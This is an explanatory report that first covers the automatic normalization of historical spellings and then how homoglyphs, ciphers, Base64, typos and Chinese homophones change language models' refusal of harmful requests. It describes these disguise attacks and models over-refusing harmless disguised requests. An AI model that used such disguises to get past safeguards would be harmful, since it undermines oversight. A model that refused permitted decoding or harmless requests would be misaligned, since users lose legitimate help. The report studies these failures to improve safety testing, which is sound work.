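Word accuracy counts all errors equally. The old Hungarian word "yduewzewlendewk" should become "üdvözülendőek". One neural system produced "üdvözülendők", missing one letter, and got the same score as if it had left the old spelling unchanged.

Bollmann therefore looked only at the wrong answers and measured what share of their letters still had to change. The plain word list had the lowest share, or tied for it, on five of the ten datasets. Its share in Portuguese was 39 percent, compared with 50 percent for cSMTiser, the statistical translation system. The list's errors are mostly old spellings it left unchanged, so Bollmann concluded that the other systems' wrong answers are often worse than the original spelling.

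The comparison is somewhat unfair to those systems because they had already corrected many words that were only a letter or two from the modern form, leaving them with harder words. The word list's small errors still include those easier words. In Hungarian, where the old spelling is very far from the modern one, the result was reversed, with 43 percent for the word list and 26 percent for cSMTiser.

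Bollmann also tested how often a system's wrong answers still had the right stem, the part of a word left after a program strips its endings. "King" and "kings" share a stem, but "bids" and "beds" do not. In English, at most 9.9 percent of any system's errors had the right stem. In Spanish, the highest share was 43.8 percent, although word accuracy was nearly the same in the two languages.

Many of the Spanish errors were misplaced accents, such as "envié" (I sent) for "envíe" (send), so Bollmann considered the Spanish errors less severe. That is probably right, but the program that finds the stems also removes accents, so it accepts "está" (is) for "ésta" (this one), a different word. The true gap between the languages must therefore be smaller than 10 against 44.

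Errors that produce a real word are the most dangerous because a reader has no reason to suspect them. Domingo and Casacuberta give a Slovene sentence about people casting lots to find out who is to blame for a misfortune. The fine-tuned language model mT5 changed "lófajo" (they cast lots) to "lažejo" (they lie) and left out the word for "misfortune". In a sentence from *Don Quixote*, mT5 and mBART both corrected all four old letters but dropped the end of the sentence, which cannot happen with a method that handles each word separately.

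Models can also add text. Clérice and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to normalize their manuscripts, and measured 140 errors per 100 letters of the correct text. The error rate can exceed 100 percent only if the output is longer than the correct text.

### From words to sentences

An accuracy of 95.2 percent, the best English result in Bollmann's main comparison, sounds high, but it amounts to about one error in every 20 words. If each word has a 95.24 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that a 20-word sentence is wholly correct is

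0.9524²⁰ ≈ 0.377

or about 38 percent. At the 97.98 percent that Tichý and colleagues report for the best language model, it is 66 percent. At the 87.3 percent of the best Icelandic system, it is under 7 percent.

Errors tend to occur together, so the assumption of independence is doubtful. A writer with odd habits repeats them in every line, and a letter about an unusual subject contains many words the system has not seen. Suppose a system gets 99 percent of words right in half of the letters and 91.5 percent in the other half. The average is about 95.2 percent, but 82 percent of sentences in the easy letters are wholly correct and 17 percent in the hard ones, or 49 percent overall. The same word accuracy could mean anything from 5 percent of sentences correct, if nearly every sentence contains exactly one error, to 95 percent, if all the errors fall in the remaining 5 percent. The true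 figure is likely to be above 38 percent, with the bad sentences concentrated in the writing of particular people.

### Other writers, other centuries

Robertson and Goldwater tested their English normalization systems on a new collection, 84 sets of letters from the 15th to the 17th century, and found large differences between writers. The training data also consisted of letters from much the same period. Nobody had normalized the new collection by hand, so they measured the benefit of normalization indirectly, using a program trained on modern English to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. On the original spelling, the program's accuracy averaged 71.0 percent, ranging from 52.0 percent in one set of letters to 82.6 percent in another.

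Normalizing the letters first clearly helped. But using the neural networks for unseen words was mostly no better than using the word list alone, even though the networks did much better on unseen words in the original data. One of the networks had a significant advantage, but only with 5,000 or 10,000 words of training. Part of the reason may be that a better spelling doesn't always change the label, since a word like "horsse" before a verb looks like a noun with or without the extra s.

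Normalizers do worse when the text differs more from what they were trained on. Rules learned from Luther's Bible improved the score by 26 points on Luther's own writing but by only eight on more varied German texts of the period, where leaving the spelling unchanged would have scored 35 percent. Clérice and colleagues trained a model on more than four million passages, and it still got 19.6 percent of Latin words wrong on their own test set and 38.5 percent wrong on another researcher's, which follows different conventions for writing down abbreviations. The usual remedy is more training on text similar to the text being normalized. *Spelling normalisation of Late Modern English* reports that retraining for a specific period and domain improved the results.

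Large language models seem to handle writers with irregular spelling better. Tichý and colleagues asked them to label parts of speech in 15 letters from 1690 to 1784, which contain spellings like "grat destress". CLAWS, an established labelling program, had scored 94.3 percent on these letters overall but 77.4 percent on one by a lower-class woman. The best language model scored about 97 percent overall and 96.3 percent on that letter. Labelling parts of speech is a different task from normalization, but if irregular spelling greatly reduced the model's accuracy, the gap between its two scores would be wider.

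### Changing words that were already right

A normalizer can also fail by changing words that are already correct. Domingo and Casacuberta give a line from a Cervantes play, "¡O mal logrado moço! Salid fuera" (O ill-fated lad! Come out). All four of their systems correctly changed "O" to "Oh" and "moço" to "mozo", the only changes needed, but they also changed "Salid", the command to come out. Three wrote "Salí" (I came out), and mT5 wrote "Sali", which is not a Spanish word.

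This kind of error matters more as spelling approaches the modern standard, because more of the words are already correct and any change makes them wrong. In Bollmann's later Slovene texts, 68.1 percent of the unseen words were already in their modern form. Norma, the tool that combines word lists, rules and edit distance, reduced the share of correct words to 50.7 percent. Ehrmanntraut found a more extreme case in German, where one tool got 30.5 percent of unseen words right, while leaving them all unchanged would have got 83.9 percent right. Names are especially prone to this error because they are often unseen and tend to resemble ordinary words.

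Language models have the same fault. *MultiLexNorm++* found that the models' most common error in modern informal writing was choosing the wrong replacement, followed by replacing words that needed no change. A separate program picked out the words to change, which probably reduced needless changes. The models also missed words that needed changing. In these cases they tended to ignore the instruction or decline to answer, perhaps because the informal words confused them.

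### Words with no modern form, and what normalization erases

Some old words have died out, so they have no modern spelling. Middle English "swithe" meant "very". A program that looks for the nearest modern word may choose "swathe", an unrelated word that differs by one letter. Replacing "swithe" with "very" would be translation, but if it is left alone, software for modern English won't recognise it. Projects handle such words by convention. Tichý and colleagues told their models not to replace obsolete words with modern synonyms, while Ehrmanntraut left extinct words out of the data, so the 99 percent accuracy does not cover them.

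Even a correct normalization loses information. Changing "þurrh" to "through" removes Orm's doubled consonant, and changing "haly" to "holy" removes a clue to where the scribe came from. Anyone studying pronunciation, dating a manuscript or trying to find out who copied it needs the original spellings.

Automatic methods can remove more than their users intended. Clérice and colleagues wanted their model to expand abbreviations and keep the medieval spelling, but it tended to replace the scribe's "f" with the classical Latin "ph", and "cio" with "tio". In Old French it replaced local spellings with those that were most common in its training data. It probably learned to do this because that data paired manuscripts with printed editions. In a typical Old French passage, about half of the words differed from the edition even though they contained no visible abbreviation. Some of these differences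 were errors in reading the handwriting, but many came from editors who had regularized the spelling.

The loss is worst when one program reads the handwriting and normalizes it in a single step, because nobody can tell a misreading from a bad normalization. Clérice and colleagues cite work on Uruguayan birth certificates in which such systems invented middle names for people who had none. They recommend keeping a faithful transcription and normalizing a copy in a separate step. They also want future systems to give several possible readings with their probabilities, so that a reader of "mlt" would see both "molt" and "moult".

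## How can a test tell a safe refusal from a failure to read?

A language model that misreads a request cannot recognize harm in it, but most tests would still record its answer as safe. The usual test disguises a set of harmful requests, sends them to a model and counts the refusals. Suppose the model refuses 95 out of 100. It may have read the requests and recognized the harm. But it could also reach 95 by refusing requests in strange letters whatever they ask for, even a pancake recipe, or by understanding nothing and replying that it can't help.

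Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on disguised requests to see whether researchers had guarded against this, and found that nine tested no harmless requests at all. Wei and colleagues, who proposed mismatched generalization, included one harmless request, but only to see whether the model could still answer it. Only one paper reported how often models wrongly flagged harmless requests in cipher, and one model did so up to 40 percent of the time. The two best-known test sets for over-refusal contain no disguised text.

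### Adding harmless requests

A test can tell a safe refusal from a failure to read by also sending matched harmless requests in the same disguise and calculating the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and zero for a model that refuses both equally often, such as one that refuses everything or one that refuses nothing.

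Zhang and colleagues measured the gap for four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, so that a model could not tell them apart by topic alone. To make a disguised version of each request, they replaced 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and added a sentence announcing the substitution. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

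| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Plain: harm gap | Homoglyphs: harmful | Homoglyphs: harmless | Homoglyphs: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

In plain text, the refusal rate for harmful requests varied by 57 points between the models. With homoglyphs it varied by only 8, and Llama's was the highest. But Llama also refused 99 of the 100 harmless requests, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful requests, but its refusal rate for them was still 61 points higher than for harmless ones.

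The 8-point spread is barely more than noise. In simulations of four identical models answering these 100 requests, the typical spread was 4 points, and it exceeded 7 in one simulation in 20. The harm gap shrank by clearly more than chance would explain for Llama, Tülu and Qwen, but not for Mistral, where it fell 9 points. In a separate experiment on successive stages of one model's training, the gap clearly grew while refusal of disguised harmful requests hardly changed.

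All four models refused more than 90 percent of the disguised harmful requests, which left little room for the models to differ. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the disguise makes models treat harmful and harmless requests alike or raises refusal rates in general, with harmful requests reaching the maximum first.

The harm gap has a weakness of its own, which is that it also depends on how willing a model is to refuse. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals with two formulas:

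d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the refusal rate on harmful requests and F is the rate on harmless ones. The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

For Mistral, the formulas show a larger change than the harm gap does. In plain text, H is 0.38 and F is 0.01, so d′ is about 2.0 and c is about 1.3. With homoglyphs, d′ is about 1.0 and c is about −0.8. Mistral became much more likely to refuse and about half as good at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, yet its harm gap fell by only 9 points. The plain-text gap could not have exceeded 38 points, because Mistral refused only 38% of harmful requests. The plain-text d′ is uncertain because it depends on a single refused harmless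 request, but the example is a good reason to publish both refusal rates and not just the difference.

Tests of guard models need to include harmless requests too. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that a guard wrongly flagged 69 of 4,234 harmless Russian requests (1.6 percent) in ordinary form and 500 of 3,599 (13.9 percent) in altered form. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this increase.

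### Separating the instructions from the letters

Unlike the plain requests, the disguised ones contained homoglyphs and came with a sentence announcing an encoding. Either difference could have caused the refusals. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a third condition, in which the same sentence introduced a request in ordinary letters. They reran all three conditions, so some figures differ slightly from those above. The table gives harm gaps in percentage points.

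| Model | Plain request | Announcement, ordinary letters | Announcement and homoglyphs | Lost to the announcement | Lost to the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 16 | −1 | 67 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 80 | 55 | 2 | 25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 | 28 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 48 | 27 | −12 | 21 |

Most of Llama's loss came from the announcement, which raised its refusal of harmless requests from 10 to 83 percent even with the letters unchanged. In Qwen the announcement made almost no difference, and the homoglyphs caused the loss. For Tülu the announcement mattered more, and the effect of the homoglyphs could be due to chance. A researcher who compared only plain and disguised requests would have attributed the loss to the homoglyphs in all three models.

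The split may understate the effect of the letters. The announcement had already reduced Llama's gap to 16 points, so the letters could hardly reduce it by more than that, even if they would have had a larger effect alone. The missing condition, homoglyphs without an announcement, is also the most realistic, because people who paste text from a website don't usually mention that some of its letters are Cyrillic.

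Gupta and Tanwisuth also found that the text around a request strongly affects refusal. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions for a conversation. Every model refused more readily when the system prompt prioritized refusing than when it prioritized answering, with an average c of 0.30 against 0.55. The prompts had less effect on d′, and the significant differences were small, such as 2.46 against 2.25. A more cautious system prompt can therefore make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it much better at recognizing them. Three of the models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

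The announcement seems to have made Llama worse at separating harmful from harmless requests, as well as readier to refuse. By the same formula, its d′ fell from about 2.8 to 1.4.

*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of control on two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The guards' false alarm rates on harmless requests in plain text differed by 22 points, so without that baseline, a difference in how often they block encoded text could look like an effect of the encoding. Placing ordinary text inside each encoding's instructions also removed the largest apparent effect.

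### Checking whether the model understood

A harm gap of zero can still mean either that the model read the requests and ignored the difference between them, or that it couldn't read them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also asked the models to decode the text and restate it. With homoglyphs, all four models did this for 88 to 98 percent of the requests, so an inability to read them doesn't explain why Llama lost its harm gap.

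They also had to check that the models read harmful and harmless requests equally well, because a difference in reading could produce a harm gap by itself. The decoding rates for the two kinds of request were within 2 points of each other in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was Tülu, which decoded 88 percent of the harmful requests in homoglyphs and 78 percent of the harmless ones. That 10-point difference is too small to explain its harm gap of 45 points.

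The results for the mathematical bold alphabet, a set of Unicode characters that look like bold Latin letters, show why the reading test matters. Mistral refused every request in this alphabet, harmful or not, and could not decode any of them. Llama read the alphabet perfectly and refused 59 percent of the harmful requests and 41 percent of the harmless ones. This gap of 18 points is small, but it shows that the complete loss with homoglyphs does not extend to every readable disguise. Qwen kept a gap of 77 points. On two encodings that none of the models could read, all four refused nearly everything, so the usual test would have given them almost perfect scores.

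Maddula handled the reading problem differently, by sorting answers into four classes. A language model wrote 300 harmful requests, and a program rewrote each in six other forms, for a total of 2,100 prompts. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered each prompt once. An answer counted as harmful compliance if the model understood the request and gave usable help, and as a safe response if it understood but gave none. If the model misunderstood the request, the answer counted as a comprehension failure. Answers that were empty or too garbled to classify were labelled indeterminate.

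The table leaves out indeterminate answers, which never exceeded 1.3 percent. The last three columns cover only the 343 cases in which a model gave harmful help with the plain request. They give counts of how the same model responded to the same request in each of the other forms.

| Form | Harmful compliance (%) | Safe response (%) | Comprehension failure (%) | Of 343: still harmful | Of 343: now safe | Of 343: now misread |
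|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 | 343 | 0 | 0 |
| Emoji added | 20.3 | 79.6 | 0.1 | 278 | 65 | 0 |
| Invisible characters | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 | 240 | 102 | 1 |
| Homoglyphs | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 | 207 | 82 | 51 |
| Digits for letters | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 | 26 | 67 | 242 |
| Digits, homoglyphs and emoji | 2.4 | 62.4 | 34.5 | 32 | 65 | 235 |
| Base64 | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 | 0 | 34 | 299 |

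With Base64, harmful compliance fell from 22.9 to 0.1 percent, mostly because the models failed to understand the prompts. Comprehension failure rose from 0.3 to 65.6 percent. Of the 343 harmful answers, 299 became comprehension failures and only 34 became safe responses. The models often said they had decoded the text and then answered a different question. Mistral gave a recipe for tomato sauce in one case and the opening lines of *Hamlet* in another. It also mistook "573p-by-573p", which is "step-by-step" written with digits, for the dimensions of an image.

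Of the 253 harmful answers with homoglyphs in the table, 207 came from the original 343. The other 46 were answers to requests that the same model had not helped with in plain text. These are the cases that would matter for mismatched generalization, and the fall in the overall rate hides them. Some may be due to chance, because each model answered each prompt only once and its answers vary between attempts.

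Mistral gave harmful help with 91 percent of the plain requests, which accounts for 273 of the 343 cases. Gemma 2's harmful compliance fell from 12 percent to less than 1 percent when the prompt contained emoji or invisible characters, and it misread none of those prompts. It may have recognized the harm more often, or it may have refused because of the odd characters themselves. The rewritten prompts also turned each request into a question, which could have affected the result. Maddula tested no harmless requests, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

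A short refusal such as "I can't help with that" counted as safe, although it doesn't show that the model understood the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe responses to about 73 percent of the Base64 prompts, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of the four models they tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, could read Base64. The two studies ran the model under different conditions, but many of those safe responses were probably refusals of text that the model could not read.

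Results for the same disguise can also differ greatly between tests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Mistral refused 91 percent of harmful requests written in homoglyphs. In Maddula's, a Mistral 7B model gave harmful help with 59 percent of such requests. The two studies used different requests, and Maddula used compressed versions of the models, asked three of them for short answers and did not tell the models that the text contained homoglyphs. Zhang and colleagues also counted as refusals some answers that Maddula would have classified differently. Both studies tested only small open models, so they provide little evidence about the leading ones.

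### When the judge is wrong

Both studies used language models as judges, because sorting 10,500 answers by hand would take too long. Disguised text causes these judges particular trouble.

Models often respond to an encoded request by repeating it. Zhang and colleagues told their judge to count these echoes, and irrelevant answers, as refusals. When they gave it 1,500 answers that only repeated the disguised text, it called every one a refusal. Two other language models relabelled a sample of the tested models' answers and estimated that about half to two-thirds of the judge's "refusals" were echoes or irrelevant replies. Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculated each harm gap without the echoes and set aside results that changed too much. The homoglyph results passed this check for all four models. The researchers also tried a judge that decides whether an attack has succeeded, but it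 reported success for 61 to 70 percent of answers to plain harmless requests, which contained no attack, so they published no success rates.

Maddula had a person check 150 answers. The person agreed with the automated judge on 93 percent of 100 randomly chosen answers. Agreement was only 60 percent on 25 extra answers from the three forms that were hardest to read, all of which the judge had labelled safe or comprehension failures. Of the 29 answers in those forms that the judge had labelled comprehension failures, the person confirmed 19 and called six safe and two harmful, so comprehension failure may be less common than the table suggests. The two harmful answers are more worrying, because if two in 29 were typical, the three forms would contain about 140 undetected harmful answers, compared with the 74 that the judge found. The sample is far too small to establish this, but it casts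 doubt on the very low rates of harmful compliance.

The choice of judge can change the result more than the choice of model. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 answers to eight judges, and the share they labelled as harmful compliance ranged from 1.0 to 24.8 percent. On a second set of 900, a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B labelled no answers as harmful compliance, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 179. The Llama judge still agreed with a reference judge on 78 percent of that set, because most of the answers were obvious refusals. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that a judge can detect the rare cases of harmful compliance.

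The judges counted between 0 and 51 refusals among the answers to the 100 encoded prompts in the first set. They agreed much better on harmful compliance, which they found in at most eight answers. Bin Safi attributes the disagreement about refusals to the lack of a class for answers to requests the model had decoded wrongly. Each judge had to put the tomato sauce recipes in some other class.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from tests of models' safeguards, some of which used random changes to letters. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance, and they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the easy refusals,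 so the judges' accuracy on a complete test would be higher.

If a judge's error rates are known, it is possible to calculate their effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula, which for refusals becomes

measured rate = (s + t − 1) × true rate + (1 − t)

where s is the share of real refusals that the judge recognizes and t is the share of other answers that it correctly recognizes as not being refusals. With the same s and t for harmful and harmless requests, the last term cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The measured harm gap is then s + t − 1 times the true one. A judge with s = 0.95 and t = 0.90 would shrink a gap of 80 points to 68.

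Errors that differ between the groups are worse, because they can reverse a comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a change to a system raises its true success rate by 2 points, to 65 percent. The judge correctly labels 90 percent of successes and 95 percent of failures. If those rates stay the same after the change, the measured gain is 1.7 points. If the judge then labels only 87 percent of successes correctly, it misses another 1.95 points (3 percent of 65), and the measured result is a loss of 0.25 points.

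This is likely to happen with disguised text. Echoes and wrongly decoded requests are rare when requests are in plain text, so a judge that does well on answers to plain requests may do badly on answers to disguised ones, and a correction based on the plain answers would be wrong.

### What a sound test has to measure

Neither study has everything a test needs. Zhang and colleagues have the harmless requests and the reading test but no human labels, while Maddula has separate classes for the answers and a human check but no harmless requests. A sound test needs at least the following:

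- **Four refusal rates**, for harmful and harmless requests in both plain and altered text. The harmless requests should match the harmful ones in topic and, if possible, in length. JailbreakBench's harmful requests average 86 characters and its harmless ones 74, although correcting for this changed Zhang and colleagues' harm gaps by at most 2.4 points.
- **The effect of any added instructions.** If the altered request comes with an announcement or an order to decode it, the test should also use those instructions with ordinary text. Where people write that way without comment, it should include the altered text alone.
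- **A reading test** on both harmful and harmless requests, with some tolerance for small slips. Zhang and colleagues at first required nearly exact copies, and had to change 328 results from "could not decode" to "decoded" when they relaxed the rule.
- **Separate counts** of refusals, harmful help, harmless help, misreadings, echoes and unusable answers. Bin Safi recommends publishing the count for every class, since a class that a judge never uses is then easy to spot.
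- **The judge's error rates**, estimated from human labels in each condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that they are the same for different models. In one example by Lee and colleagues, it takes about 200 human labels to narrow the uncertainty in a rate to 10 points.
- **The uncertainty of each result.** With 100 requests per rate, Zhang and colleagues could not reliably detect differences below about 15 points. Repeating a run also moved the harm gap by 1 to 6 points, even though they had set the models to choose the likeliest token every time.

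## Do misspellings, look-alike characters and ciphers weaken refusal?

A model that cannot read Morse code cannot help with a harmful request written in it. Under mismatched generalization, learning to read a form of writing may therefore make a model less safe when responding to it.

### Nine ciphers and five models

In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models from 2024 to decode a set of texts. The set had 78 harmless texts, including headlines, medical advice and lines of Shakespeare, as well as 100 harmful requests and 100 opening lines of harmful answers, both from JailbreakBench. Every text appeared in each of nine ciphers, making 2,502 items. The prompt named the nine ciphers and gave a solved example of each, but the model had to work out which one was used.

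The models could read Caesar and Morse, and at least the best one could read Atbash, which swaps a with z, b with y and so on. On the other six ciphers, no model averaged more than 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bacon's cipher writes each letter as five As and Bs. Rail Fence writes the text in a zigzag over several lines and then copies out each line in turn. Vigenère varies the shift from letter to letter according to a keyword, and Playfair replaces pairs of letters using a grid. The last two, RSA and AES, are modern encryption methods.

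Maskey and colleagues concluded that models read only the ciphers that occur in their pretraining data. That is plausible for Caesar and Morse, but length may also matter, since Bacon's cipher multiplied the number of tokens by almost eight. Nobody can read AES-encrypted text without the key, but the RSA in this test was far weaker than standard RSA. It encrypted one letter at a time, so the same letter always became the same number, and a patient person could have solved the longer texts by hand.

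The table gives the percentage of texts that each model decoded with every character right.

| Model | Caesar: harmless | Caesar: harmful requests | Caesar: harmful answers | Morse: harmless | Morse: harmful requests | Morse: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 64 | 78 | 95 | 61 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 76 | 95 | 86 | 86 | 89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 30 | 51 | 56 | 37 | 18 |
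| Mistral Large | 8 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude was the best reader and was much less likely to decode harmful texts than harmless ones. GPT-4o read nearly as well but decoded harmful Morse as readily as harmless Morse. The two weakest readers could read too little for their results to be evidence about safety.

### Decoding a question is not answering it

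Maskey and colleagues calculate two differences for each model. The first, which they call the safety of instruction refusal, is the model's score on harmless texts minus its score on harmful requests. The second, generation safety, is the model's score on harmless texts minus its score on harmful answers. They want the first difference to be small and the second to be large.

The first should be small, which means that the model should decode harmful requests. A user who asks for a decoding is only asking what the text says. If the text turns out to be a question about how to break into a house, decoding it doesn't explain how to do so. A moderator checking a reported message or a teacher with a confiscated note has good reason to want it decoded. Refusing is a form of over-refusal, because reading a request is not the same as carrying it out. Decoding a harmful answer is different because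 the model itself then writes out the harmful text.

The case for withholding decoded answers is weaker for ciphers like Caesar and Morse. Whoever encoded the text already has it, and anyone else can decode it with a free website. The "harmful answers" in the test were also only short openings in which an assistant agrees to help, and they contained hardly any instructions. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using more varied examples.

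Claude did badly by their standard because it lost 35 points on requests and only 21 on answers in the Caesar cipher. But the same results are encouraging evidence that a model can detect harm in enciphered text.

### Refusals and slips

A lower score on harmful text may also come from misreading, because a single wrong letter prevents an exact match. Maskey and colleagues also report BLEU, a score that gives partial credit for matching words and phrases. Comparing the two scores helps to separate refusals from misreadings. A refusal shares almost no words with the hidden text, so it lowers both scores about equally, while misreading one word loses the exact match but lowers BLEU much less.

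With the Caesar cipher, Claude's exact-match and BLEU scores were both 35 points lower on harmful requests than on harmless texts. With Morse, both were 34 points lower. Claude therefore probably refused about a third of these requests outright. With Atbash, exact matches fell by 32 points but BLEU by only 9, so most of the lost matches must have been near misses. Claude had almost no trouble decoding harmless Atbash texts, yet it seems to have decoded many harmful requests in Atbash that it refused to decode in Caesar. Its refusal may have depended on how familiar the cipher was, which would support mismatched generalization, although one model and three ciphers are weak evidence.

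The drops for the two GPT models in Caesar look mostly like mistakes. Exact matches on harmful requests fell by 14 points for GPT-4o and 28 for GPT-4o mini, while BLEU fell by 3 and 8. Maskey and colleagues suggest instead that safety training suppresses exact copies of harmful text more than partial ones, and they describe models changing the one dangerous word. That may have happened in some cases, but the models made similar mistakes with harmless text. For example, GPT-4o mini turned "Patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations". The harmless texts also included well-known quotations, which a model can partly guess.

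The larger limitation is that Maskey and colleagues only asked the models to decode the requests. A model that decodes a request might still refuse to carry it out.

They also tried several safeguards around GPT-4o. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, made almost no difference when it checked only the encoded input: GPT-4o exactly decoded 73 percent of harmful requests in Caesar cipher, compared with 76 percent without the guard. When Llama Guard also checked the output, the figure fell to 7 percent because the decoded text was in plain English, which the guard could read. GPT-4o still decoded 91 percent of the harmless texts. A filter that blocks statistically unlikely text cut the share of harmless Caesar texts decoded from 90 to 10 percent but let Morse through, so it reacted to the text's appearance rather than its content.

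Maskey and colleagues prefer an input check that warns the model instead of blocking the request, so that the model can decode the text but respond to it cautiously.

### From Morse code to Napoleon's generals

The scores of these 2024 models are now out of date. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve an 1809 coded letter to one of Napoleon's generals. It took six hours, and he needed to learn very little about codebreaking. The letter gives troop positions in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October 2026 that people had solved most of them with AI since mid-September. They used general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

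Some of these ciphers had gone unsolved because nobody had time to work on them. Church told The Straits Times that historians have more important problems to solve, and that AI mostly adds persistence. Even so, models have improved quickly. *Rashid* (2026) cites 2025 work by Guo and colleagues in which models could not reason consistently in simple shift ciphers even when they had the rules. The historian Benjamin Breen has tried GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 17th-century letters. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) writes that teams of historians working with such models could now make numerous discoveries, which was not true as recently as 2025.

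A model that decodes a cipher step by step will usually write out the plain text, so a harmful request then appears in the ordinary spelling that safety training covered. A model that reads the cipher fluently may answer without writing out the request first. If written-out text triggers refusal more reliably, step-by-step decoding would be safer than fluent reading, and a test would have to record which method the model used.

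### Typing errors

In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on harmful requests with small everyday changes, including typing errors and rephrasings. Some changes led a model to help with a request it had previously refused, while others had the opposite effect.

A refusal rate can hide such changes. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and a typing error in each turns five refusals into help and five helpful answers into refusals, the refusal rate is still 90 percent. But someone who tries both spellings gets help with 15 requests instead of 10. Homoglyphs had this kind of two-way effect in Maddula's tests.

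A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, even if the wording is identical. Researchers therefore need to measure how often this happens and subtract that rate from the rate of switches they see with altered text.

### Homophones and split characters

Chinese gives writers more ways to vary a word, because thousands of characters share only about 400 syllables, not counting tones. People online joke about a tragedy (悲剧) by writing "cups" (杯具), since both are pronounced "beiju". They also split characters into their parts, so 好 (good) becomes 女子 (woman).

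Much unusual spelling is play or habit. Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026), in *Beyond English and Evasion*, give the example of someone who relieves stress by punching a pillow (枕头) and types the word's first character in Latin letters, as "zhen". They judge the spelling to be a habit and think a model should simply give a friendly answer. Their 1,897 prompts, all written by a native speaker, are meant to test whether models can tell such messages from dangerous ones.

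In *CSSBench*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested ten Chinese models with at most 8 billion parameters on about 900 harmful prompts. They altered only the sensitive words, using Pinyin, homophones, look-alike characters, inserted symbols or invisible characters. The models gave unsafe answers to between 31 and 39 percent of the altered prompts.

The models that did best on ordinary Chinese generally lost the most. Zhou and colleagues report the relative change for each of six subject areas. The table shows approximate average rates of unsafe answers for four of the models, calculated from these changes.

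| Model | Ordinary Chinese (%) | Altered Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31 | 36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 35 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 39 | 36 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the alterations reduced safety more in the larger models. Mismatched generalization predicts this if the larger models understand more of the altered text. But Qwen3-8B was also the safest model before the alterations, so its safety had the furthest to fall. It lost most of that advantage but ended up no less safe than the others.

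Hunyuan-1.8B gave unsafe answers to about 31 percent of altered prompts, slightly fewer than Qwen3-8B. The benchmark also includes 250 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and the published totals imply that Hunyuan-1.8B refused roughly three-quarters of them, while Qwen3-8B refused about one in six. Qwen3-8B therefore made the fewest errors overall. The harmless questions were not altered in the same way, so the harm gap for altered Chinese remains unknown.

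The study also did not test whether the models could read the altered text, so a model like Hunyuan-7B may have given fewer unsafe answers to it because it understood less of it. The judge, Qwen3Guard, belongs to the same family as three of the tested models and also had to read the altered prompts.

One alteration replaced simplified Chinese characters with traditional ones, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The main results pool all the alterations, so they do not show whether this one weakens refusal.

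### What a developer's overall figure can hide

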